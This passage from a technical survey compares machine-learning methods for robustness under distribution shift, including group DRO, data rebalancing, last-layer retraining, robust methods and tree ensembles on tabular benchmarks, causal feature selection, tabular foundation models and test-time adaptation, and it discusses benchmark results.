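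where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two forms are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. For the same reason, a model with a low risk on its worst group has a low risk on any mixture of the groups, so it is protected against any change in their proportions.

In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and updates it at each training step, using the group's current average loss $L_g$:

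$$q_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

It then adjusts the model to reduce $\sum_g q_g L_g$. Suppose four groups start with 25% of the weight each, $\eta=0.1$, and one group has a loss of 2.1 while the others each have a loss of 0.1. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the high-loss group would end up with 71% of the weight.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so somebody has to label the backgrounds. Just Train Twice (JTT) tries to avoid this by estimating which examples belong to the neglected groups. It trains an ordinary model for a few passes through the data, collects the examples that the model gets wrong, and then trains a new model on data in which those examples appear many times. This assumes that a briefly trained model relies mostly on the background, so that its mistakes are mostly birds on the unusual background.

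### Rebalancing on four benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues compared these two algorithms with four ways of balancing the data. Each balancing method evens out either the classes or the groups, by subsampling (deleting examples from the larger ones until all are the same size) or by resampling (drawing examples from the smaller ones more often, which Idrissi and colleagues call reweighting).

They used three datasets besides Waterbirds. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, and the task is to recognize blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, so a model can use gender as a cue. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" are a cue for contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

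Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each dataset, with five runs per setting. They chose among the trained models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
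| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class resampling | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group resampling | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best average, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2 and group DRO 81.3. Among methods that don't use group labels in training, class resampling beats JTT by two points on average, and class subsampling does worse than ERM.

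Group subsampling works well with very little data. On Waterbirds, it keeps 56 images from each group, so the network trains on 224 images instead of 4,795. That is enough partly because the network was already pretrained on ImageNet.

Balancing MultiNLI keeps a similar share of the data, about 4%, but is nine points behind group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how common the cue is. Only about 7% of the MultiNLI training examples contain one of the negation words, whereas every Waterbirds image has a background. Balancing MultiNLI throws away most of the data to remove a cue that rarely matters. Group DRO can shift weight towards the groups with high loss without completely cutting the link between cue and label. This explanation is a conjecture, but group DRO's advantage is large and appears in other work. Nam and colleagues got 76.6% with it on the same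 dataset.

Rebalancing also takes less compute to tune. ERM and the balancing methods have four hyperparameters each, compared with five for group DRO and six for JTT. A pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes with group subsampling, 39 with group DRO and 74 with JTT. The difference in total training time can be smaller, because a subsampled dataset has fewer examples and may need more passes. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled model came after about 175 passes and the best group DRO model after 6.

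Group subsampling depends much less on regularization than the other methods. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models trained with weak regularization and no early stopping, it lost 1.5 points, while group DRO lost 10.3 and group resampling 12. A linear model shows why this could happen. If a straight line can separate the classes, logistic regression without regularization eventually settles on the line with the widest margin. That line depends only on the examples nearest to it, regardless of their weights, so resampling has no effect in the long run. Subsampling can move the line because it deletes some of those examples.

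As in domain generalization, the ERM baseline varies widely between studies. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 79.7% in Idrissi and colleagues' tests but 47.2% in the results that Nam and colleagues list. This gap is far wider than any difference between group DRO and group balancing.

### Group labels

Group labels mattered more in the validation data than in the training data. Using them in training raised the best data-balancing score from 76.2 to 78.8. But when Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

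Labels that a developer needs for validation can also help train the model. Nam and colleagues use them this way in a two-stage method called Spread Spurious Attribute. They first train a network to predict the attribute, such as the background, from the few labelled examples and from its own confident guesses on the rest. Confident guesses come sooner for common groups, so the method sets a separate confidence threshold for each group to keep the numbers used from each roughly equal. On CelebA, this raised the share of blond men in the examples used from 0.7% to 29.5%. They then train a new model on the inferred groups with group DRO.

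Group DRO worked about as well with inferred group labels as with true ones. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.0% with inferred labels and 89.2% with true labels, compared with 86.7% for JTT. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the attribute predictor was trained on only 58 labelled images, six of them from the smallest group. Replacing group DRO with another robust training method gave similar results on Waterbirds and slightly worse ones on CelebA. The main comparisons don't include plain rebalancing on the inferred groups. Since group subsampling with true labels reached 89.1% in Idrissi and colleagues' tests, much of the benefit on Waterbirds may come from inferring the groups rather than from group DRO.

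### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

All of this evidence comes from four datasets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, and trained more than 10,000 models. They describe each input by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$, such as the shape of the bird, and an attribute $a$, such as the background. The probability of a label then has three factors:

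$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

Only the last two factors, which correspond to the 18.9 and the 3.3 in the Waterbirds example, change under subpopulation shift. Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which the training data can be skewed: an attribute is a spurious cue for the label, some classes are rare, some attribute values are rare, or some attribute values never occur in training.

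They also balanced the training data separately for each network's featurizer and classifier. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Problem in the training data | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare classes | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attribute values | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Missing attribute values | −0.4 | −0.4 |

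Without group labels, the 20 methods consistently improved on ERM when there was a spurious cue or a rare class, helped little when attribute values were rare, and often did worse than ERM when attribute values were missing.

Averaged over the twelve datasets, ERM scored 59.9, JTT 60.1, class resampling 64.3 and group DRO 64.5. Group DRO had no group labels here and treated each class as a group, so it used only class labels, as class resampling did. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections also consistently raised worst-group accuracy, much as it helped with unseen domains.

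Yang and colleagues found a simple way to choose a model without group labels, by picking the one with the best accuracy on its worst class. On six datasets, this lost an average of 1.8 points compared with an oracle that picked the model with the best worst-group accuracy, while choosing by overall accuracy lost 15.0. The difference between the two methods was largest on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where worst-class selection lost 0.4 points and overall accuracy lost 30.9. On CelebA, worst-class selection still lost 5.0 points, so group labels remain useful there.

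Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. For example, a model may find more of the sick patients in a neglected group but also raise more false alarms.

### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced as deep feature reweighting, had the highest average in these tests, 66.2. It trains the whole network with ERM, then freezes everything except the last layer and refits that layer, as a logistic regression, on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. The original version averages the weights from ten such fits on different balanced subsets. This is data balancing applied to a linear model, though it works best with held-out data that has group labels.

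With those labels, it scores 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, the two standard image datasets, compared with 69.1% and 62.6% for ERM (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*). So an ordinary network can learn enough about the birds and still give the background too much weight in its last layer.

When Yang and colleagues ran the method without group labels, balancing only the classes, it reached 89.0% on Waterbirds but only 73.7% on CelebA. A likely reason is that the Waterbirds validation images are much less skewed than the training images. About one in ten of the 58 validation images that Nam and colleagues used showed a waterbird on land, compared with one in 86 training images. The last layer can learn to ignore the cue from held-out data in which it fails fairly often, even without group labels.

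### When balancing backfires

Class balancing needs no extra labels, but it can make a spurious cue stronger. On Waterbirds, class subsampling cuts the number of landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, leaving only about 56 on water, but it keeps all 1,057 waterbirds on water. Among images with a water background, waterbirds outnumber landbirds by 5.7 to 1 before balancing and 19 to 1 after. LaBonte and colleagues found that class subsampling reduces worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which they attribute to the loss of landbirds on water.

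The rarest group in CelebA is blond men, who belong to the smaller class. Class subsampling deletes only people who aren't blond, so the share of blond men rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. It was the best class-balancing method that LaBonte and colleagues tried on this dataset. Whether class subsampling helps seems to depend on which class contains the rarest group, although Idrissi and colleagues had advised against it in general.

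LaBonte and colleagues also tried giving the smaller class more influence, either by drawing its examples more often or by multiplying their loss. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training and ended up no better than without balancing. They believe the network overfits the few examples of the rare group, which it sees repeatedly. They trained without early stopping, and on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual. Careful early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, which fits with Idrissi and colleagues getting better results from resampling after tuning with group labels.

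LaBonte and colleagues' remedy is to combine deletion with resampling. A developer deletes examples from the larger class until the ratio is, for example, 2 to 1, and then resamples to make up the difference. This was the best class-balancing method on Waterbirds, at 81.1%, and on CivilComments, at 77.6%. On all three datasets, choosing the ratio by worst-class accuracy led to the same ratio as choosing it with group labels. Larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy when the classes were suitably balanced, but with no balancing or the wrong kind, extra size made little difference or lowered it.

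### A recent method against a balanced baseline

Park and colleagues claim the best worst-group accuracy on all six datasets they tested with a method called SCER, which adds two terms to group DRO. They compute the average features of each group and derive two directions from them. The spurious direction $\Delta_s$ is the difference between backgrounds within a class, and the core direction $\Delta_c$ is the difference between classes on the same background. For a two-class classifier with weights $\beta$ and features with covariance $\Sigma$, the loss is in essence

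$$L = L_{\text{DRO}}+\lambda_s\,\frac{\beta^\top\Delta_s}{\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}}-\lambda_c\,\frac{\beta^\top\Delta_c}{\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}}$$

Training therefore discourages the classifier from using the spurious direction and encourages it to use the core one. In support of this, Park and colleagues prove that the worst-group error rises with the spurious quantity and falls with the core one. The proof assumes that the features in each group follow a normal distribution with the same covariance and that the cue predicts the label almost perfectly in training. It also uses signed differences, whereas the method uses absolute values, so the proof motivates the method but does not fully apply to it.

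The main comparison includes resampling, which SCER beats by 13.5 points on Waterbirds. But resampling scores only 77.7% in that comparison, while Idrissi and colleagues got 87.6% from group resampling. The fuller table in the appendix includes two stronger simple methods, weighting the loss by group size and last-layer retraining. In the table below, MetaShift involves telling cats from dogs when the background is a cue, and ColorMNIST is a version of Colored MNIST.

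| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 82.6 | 30.9 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 85.6 | 72.2 |
| Loss weighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0 | 90.4 | 85.4 | 67.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| SCER | 91.2 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 73.6 |

SCER beats the best simple method on each dataset by 0.2, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.2 points. Only the lead on CelebA is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Picking the best simple method separately for each dataset slightly favours the simple methods, since no single one is best everywhere. ColorMNIST also leaves little room for improvement, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong and a model that used only the digit would score about 75%.

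On the text datasets, SCER beats resampling by 0.7 points on CivilComments and by 4.5 on MultiNLI. Group DRO achieves most of that gain on MultiNLI, scoring 76.0% to SCER's 76.8%.

SCER has a much bigger advantage when the cue is very strong. With colour matching the label in 99% of the ColorMNIST training images, it reached 56.0%, compared with 45.4% for resampling and 38.7% for group DRO, though the resampling score varied by about ten points between runs. Park and colleagues then removed one combination of digit class and colour from the training data. SCER reached 59.6%, group DRO 44.1%, resampling 16.3% and ERM 9.7%. The more elaborate method therefore succeeded in a case that rebalancing can't fix, although on a synthetic dataset. However, the standard ColorMNIST validation set contains both colours in equal proportions, and a developer with such data could retrain the last layer on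 it, an option that the main comparison for the missing group doesn't include.

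## Do elaborate models hold up better on tabular records from new places and times?

Most of the evidence so far comes from images and text. Banks, hospitals and statistical agencies keep much of their data in tables, where neural networks have never dominated as they have with images. In the largest tests of tabular data under shift, no elaborate method consistently beat ordinary boosted decision trees. Restricting a model to variables that cause the outcome didn't help either. But boosted trees are not simple in Hand's sense. Newer pretrained models reportedly beat them on standard benchmarks, though hardly anyone has compared the two under shift.

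### Fifteen tasks from public records

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks and split each into a training distribution and a new one. The baselines were a plain neural network and three kinds of gradient-boosted trees: XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The study compared these baselines with five neural networks designed for tables and a range of robust methods, including group DRO, IRM, CORAL and DANN. It tuned each method over 100 trials per task and chose the model with the best accuracy on validation data from the training distribution.

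No model consistently beat the boosted trees, in or out of distribution. The table shows how much accuracy the XGBoost or LightGBM model with the best validation results lost on seven of the tasks.

| Prediction | What differs in the new data | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home equity loan (HELOC) | Outside estimate of the borrower's risk | 22.6 |
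| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Readmission to hospital | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Income above $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

Accuracy fell only slightly under the three regional shifts, but it fell by about 33 percentage points when models were tested on new schools. We can't infer from these figures how often shift lowers accuracy in general, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which a well-tuned baseline's accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount.

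In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together across tasks and models, with a correlation of 0.81. Some of the robust methods had smaller drops than the baselines, but only because they were less accurate in distribution, and they were no more accurate out of distribution. The drop tended to be larger when label frequencies changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. Methods designed for label shift did not remove the drop and often lowered accuracy both in and out of distribution.

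The comparison favours trees in one respect, because Gardner and colleagues ran the robust objectives on neural networks. When group DRO loses to XGBoost, the cause may be the network rather than the objective. They tried a few combinations of robust objectives with better networks and saw no real change, but called for more extensive tests. They also included no linear model, so TableShift supports a simple objective, ERM, applied to a fairly complex model.

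### What changes between places

WhyShift, the benchmark behind the income examples from Liu and colleagues, does include linear models. It compares 22 methods on seven shifts, with 200 hyperparameter settings per method and more than 86,000 model configurations in all. The methods include logistic regression, a support vector machine, a plain neural network, tree ensembles, distributionally robust training, rebalancing and fairness constraints.

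Tree ensembles were competitive in the new place or period in six of the seven settings, but they lost as much accuracy as the other methods. Liu and colleagues suspect that trees score well on the new data only because they fit the old data better. They added the rebalancing and fairness methods to XGBoost, so that comparison holds the model fixed. Neither group clearly improved on XGBoost alone. Distributionally robust training, applied to a plain network, was competitive on three shifts and weak on the others, and its results varied a lot with its hyperparameters.

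The table shows the five settings not mentioned earlier, with the drop for XGBoost in each and the share of that drop due to a Y|X-shift.

| Prediction | Shift | Drop (points) | Share from Y\|X-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
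| Whether a person has moved house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

The shift over time came mostly from changes in the inputs, unlike the four shifts between places. Liu and colleagues also examined 169 pairs of training and test data in which performance fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of these pairs, more than half of the drop came from a Y|X-shift, a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs (their introduction gives 80%). Where Y|X-shifts were strong, the ranking of methods varied across test datasets, and in-distribution accuracy poorly predicted out-of-distribution accuracy.

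This seems to contradict TableShift, where Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between concept shift and the size of the drop. The results may differ partly because label shift also changes $P(y\mid x)$, so the same drop can count as label shift in one analysis and as Y|X-shift in the other. The benchmarks also contain different shifts. TableShift often splits people by insurance, disability or education, while most shifts in WhyShift are between states or cities.

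If the relation has changed because the table lacks a relevant variable, a better algorithm can do little to help. Liu and colleagues used a shallow decision tree to find where models fitted in California and in Puerto Rico disagreed most. The largest disagreements concerned college-educated people in fields such as management, law and education. These jobs depend on communication, and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, so the researchers added a column for English proficiency from the census files. XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, while its accuracy in California hardly changed. The same column brought no significant gain in South Dakota, so a developer would need to know something about the place where the model will be used to choose the right column.

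A small amount of new data also helped. Adding 250 labelled records of Puerto Ricans from the group with the largest disagreement improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random.

### Ships and weather

In the third benchmark, *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023), the strong baseline is a plain neural network. The benchmark has three regression datasets, in which the model predicts a quantity instead of a class. In two of them the quantity is the power a cargo ship uses, with real sensor readings in one and synthetic readings in the other. In the third it is air temperature. The test data are later than the training data, and the out-of-distribution part of the test data also has different wind speeds or climates.

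ERM's average error on the real ships was 996 kW in familiar conditions and 1,576 kW in new ones. The nine alternative training objectives had average errors between 1,531 and 1,784 kW in new conditions. The best, a version of IRM, beat ERM by much less than ERM's results varied between runs. On the other two datasets, the best alternative beat ERM by less than 2%.

Kolesnikov then replaced the plain network with three more advanced ones, using only the real ship data. MLP-PLR and MLP-T-LR turn each number into a vector before processing it, and FT-Transformer uses the same attention mechanism as language models. The table shows average error in kW under ERM.

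| Network | Validation, new conditions | Test, familiar conditions | Test, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 628 | 996 | 1,576 |
| MLP-PLR | 571 | 879 | 2,215 |
| MLP-T-LR | 568 | 1,272 | 2,201 |
| FT-Transformer | 582 | 1,046 | 1,883 |

All three advanced networks did better than the plain one on validation data from new conditions but worse on the later test data. The plain network also had the lowest OOD test error with each of the other nine objectives, though in a few cases only barely. MLP-PLR usually fitted familiar conditions better than the plain network but still did worse on the OOD test data.

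The choice of validation data mattered more than the objective. When Kolesnikov selected the plain ERM network using validation data from familiar conditions instead of new ones, its error in familiar conditions fell to 619 kW, but its error in new conditions rose to 2,253 kW, about as bad as MLP-PLR's. On these ships, a closer fit to familiar conditions went with larger errors in new ones, whichever network was used. Hand predicted this pattern, but the evidence here comes from a single dataset, and neither model compared is linear.

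### Do causes travel better than correlations?

A model might hold up better if it used only the causes of the outcome. Suppose a hospital predicts diabetes from obesity and from insurance coverage. Obesity contributes to the disease through the body, which works much the same everywhere, but the link between diabetes and insurance depends on local rules. Causal theory makes this precise. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every distribution that someone could produce by intervening on the features while leaving alone the process that generates the outcome. If the table includes all direct causes, the model $f_\theta$ that uses just those causes, with their true coefficients, has the smallest possible worst-case loss:

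$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))]$$

The guarantee concerns the worst case, and interventions in $\mathcal{Q}$ can be arbitrarily large. Under a mild shift, a model that also uses non-causal features may do better.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the idea on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They sorted each task's features by hand, using published research and, for medical questions, a practitioner's advice.

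- Causal: the feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue. For diabetes they chose sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past.
- Arguably causal: all of the above, plus features for which an effect is plausible but uncertain or may run both ways. Obesity makes diabetes more likely, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
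- Anti-causal: the outcome almost certainly affects the feature, and not the reverse. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure and heart disease.

The causal sets contained only 4 of 25 features for diabetes, 4 of 23 for income, and 5 of 7,491 for death in intensive care. Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and robust methods on each set, chose models by in-distribution validation accuracy, and compared the best results.

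Models with all the features had the highest accuracy both in and out of distribution in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Their accuracy also dropped significantly less out of distribution than that of the causal models in seven tasks. The causal models had a smaller drop only for hospital mortality, because they predicted the most common outcome for nearly everyone. Models with the arguably causal features did better than the causal models, and their drops were indistinguishable from those of the models with all the features in 15 tasks. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks that had any, even though anti-causal features alone did very badly in two of the new domains.

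Algorithms that look for stable or causal relations did no better than the hand-made lists. IRM and four related methods never improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features. Three causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer causes from the data, usually found none. One listed the number of weeks someone had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

### The reply about unstable causes

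Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots for three tasks in which the full models had the largest lead. The plots show how each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. Many of the features with the largest changes were ones Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal, such as birthplace and race for income, and age for public insurance. For many non-causal features, the relation hardly changed. If a true causal mechanism stays the same everywhere, either the labels were wrong or an unrecorded variable affected both the features and the outcome.

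To show that causal models can win, they generated data from

$$y = a\,x + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the non-causal ones, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1. The training data have $s=1$. With $s=1$ in the test data too, the model with all features won, and with $s=-1$ the model that used only $x$ won. The point where the ranking changes is easy to work out if $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent. With $v$ as the variance of $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$ and plenty of training data, the expected squared errors are

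$$\text{all features: } 1+(1-s)^2v \qquad\qquad \text{only } x\text{: } 1+s^2v$$

The causal model, which leaves out the non-causal features, is better only when $s$ is below one half, meaning those features have lost more than half of their effect. In the formula, $\mathbf{r}$ also helps to produce $y$, just as $x$ does. So the example is about stable and unstable features, and calling the unstable ones non-causal is a further assumption.

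Nastl and Hardt anticipated the objection that they had mislabeled which features were causal, and trained 468,000 additional models to test it. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set. The exceptions were all in the task about students' answers, where OOD accuracy improved without the column for the skill being tested. That skill clearly affects whether the answer is right, so these exceptions don't support using only causal features.

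These checks handle one mislabelled feature well, but not a variable that nobody recorded. They also cover few of the possible larger errors, since even 23 features have more than eight million subsets. Still, the two papers mostly agree on the main point. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that real tables meet its conditions, and Machlanski and colleagues show one way these tables fail to meet them. A developer who has no data from the new place can't check which features will be stable there, so the reply explains the result but doesn't give a better rule for choosing features.

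### Hidden causes and extra columns

A third group puts the blame on variables that nobody recorded. Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *When Shifts Happen*, slides for an ICLR paper that they cite as "Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency", start from a hidden confounder, meaning an unrecorded variable that affects both the features and the outcome. Its distribution differs between environments $E$, such as states. They measure a model by the mutual information $I(Y;\hat Y)$, which is how much its prediction $\hat Y$ reveals about the outcome $Y$. In general this depends on several terms that describe the shift. If the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features, they argue, those terms cancel and leave

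$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\phi(X);Y\mid E)-I(\phi(X);Y\mid\hat Y)$$

The first term is the information that the model's internal features $\phi(X)$ contain about the outcome within each environment, and the second is the part of that information the final prediction fails to use. CORAL and DANN make the features look alike across environments, which does not by itself improve either term. *When Shift Happens* (2025), an earlier preprint with nearly the same title, concludes that a model under such shifts needs relations specific to each environment as well as invariant ones.

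A non-causal column can help here if it carries information about the hidden variable. English proficiency may have been such a column in Puerto Rico, although it could also affect income directly.

As evidence for the theory, the slides give a "sign consistency" score for each term but don't define it. It appears to measure how often accuracy rises or falls with a term as the formula predicts. For XGBoost, the score is 0.89 for the first term above but only 0.17 for the second. If so, the data support only the first term of the simplified formula.

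The accuracies are easier to interpret. This table shows OOD accuracy with Nastl and Hardt's three sets of features.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Plain network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining columns raised XGBoost's accuracy by 0.3 points and slightly lowered the accuracy of the plain network, group DRO and VREx. So there is much stronger evidence against using very short lists of causes than for using every column.

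Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, offer a reason why trees can tolerate extra columns. On synthetic tables without any shift, they restricted each model to exactly the features that carried all the available information about the outcome. This cut the median error by 24% for a plain network but by only 4% for XGBoost, which already ignores most useless columns when choosing splits. Feature sets estimated by causal discovery algorithms rarely did better than the full table. Leaving out a useful feature also did more harm than keeping a useless one. In the linear case, the harm from useless features shrinks as the data grow, while the harm from a missing one remains.

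### Pretrained models for tables

A tabular foundation model replaces fitting with pretraining. TabPFN, the best known, is a neural network trained on millions of synthetic tables. A user gives it a labelled table together with new rows, and it predicts their labels in one pass, without any further training. It approximates an average over the processes $\theta$ that could have produced the labelled table $D$:

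$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

The standard model is pretrained on data in which the labelled rows and the new rows come from the same process, so it is not trained to handle shift. The developers' report *TabPFN-3* (2026) claims that such models have displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks, but those benchmarks do not test for shift.

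Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, compared an earlier version of the model with tree ensembles under shift, using data from TableShift and WhyShift. They concluded that trees were still the best general choice and that TabPFN v2 performed poorly under Y|X-shifts. They recommended it for small datasets, balanced classes and covariate shift. Their overall conclusion also takes in other problems, such as missing columns and new classes, so it does not rank the models on shift alone. The statistical study *TabPFN* (2025) similarly reports that the model can sometimes beat specialized methods under covariate shift without any adjustment.

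Newer versions may have changed the ranking. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including TabPFN v3, on three TableShift tasks. Average AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift, and models that did better in distribution tended to do better out of distribution. The drop was smallest for voting, the only regional shift, although two of the nine models needed too much memory to produce results on that task.

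Loza and colleagues didn't test tree-based models, and their results can't be compared with TableShift's because they report AUROC while TableShift reports accuracy. Accuracy can fall sharply when a label becomes much more or less common, whereas AUROC measures only ranking. That may be why the loan task shows a moderate drop in their results but a 22.6-point drop for boosted trees in TableShift. Their finding that pretraining on real tables doesn't improve robustness is doubtful, because they class TabFM as pretrained on real data but describe its training tables as synthetic.

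Drift-Resilient TabPFN includes shift in its pretraining by using synthetic tables whose underlying causal relations change over time. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested it on 14 datasets and reported an average change in OOD performance of −1.4 percentage points, and −2.2 points on the datasets where shift did real harm. The three datasets that it made measurably worse, PACS, CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, consist of images converted into tables of features, unlike the drifting records it was designed for. But every shift that had harmed the standard model also harmed this one.

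## Do methods that adapt or judge themselves on new data beat leaving the model alone?

Unlike most of the methods so far, test-time adaptation keeps changing the model while it is in use, without labels to show whether its predictions are right. This can raise accuracy for a while, but over long runs most such methods leave the model less accurate than the original. Regularly restoring the original weights prevents most of the damage, and a newer method does better by adjusting when and how much to reset. Other methods leave the model unchanged and estimate how far to trust it. Their estimates are often good under mild shift, but none of these methods gives reliable estimates under hard shift.

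### Adapting without labels

Suppose a model trained on clear photographs starts to receive foggy ones. Tent, the method on which most later ones build, does the following with each batch of new images:

1. The model gives each image a probability $y_c$ for every class $c$.
2. Tent measures how unsure each prediction is by its entropy, $H(y)=-\sum_c y_c\log y_c$.
3. It changes a few parameters $\theta$ slightly so that the average entropy of the $B$ images falls:

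$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}H\big(f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The parameters are in the batch normalization layers, which standardize the network's internal values using each batch's mean and variance, then rescale and shift them.

Tent minimises the entropy of the model's predictions, whether or not they are correct. For example, it pushes a prediction of 70% against 30%, which has an entropy of 0.61, towards 90% against 10%, which has an entropy of 0.33. If the favoured class is wrong, the update strengthens the mistake and leaves the model slightly worse for the next batch. A model can also reach zero entropy by putting every image in the same class with complete confidence, which makes it useless. Over a long run, adapted models can drift towards this state and predict only a few classes.

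### Resetting at fixed intervals

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) suspected in *RDumb* that earlier tests were too short to show whether accuracy falls as a model keeps adapting. The usual test ran through 15 corruptions of ImageNet photographs, such as motion blur, with 750,000 images in total. They built a test with 7.5 million images per run, in which one corruption gradually fades while another grows. It has easy, medium and hard versions, and at each step they chose severities that kept the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 close to 34%, 17% or 2%, respectively. A fall in accuracy during a run therefore comes from the adaptation, not from harder images.

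Here, a model counts as collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the original, unadapted model. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. ETA ignores predictions that are very uncertain or that resemble earlier ones, and EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The table shows average accuracy with ResNet-50.

| Method | Older, shorter test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
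|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

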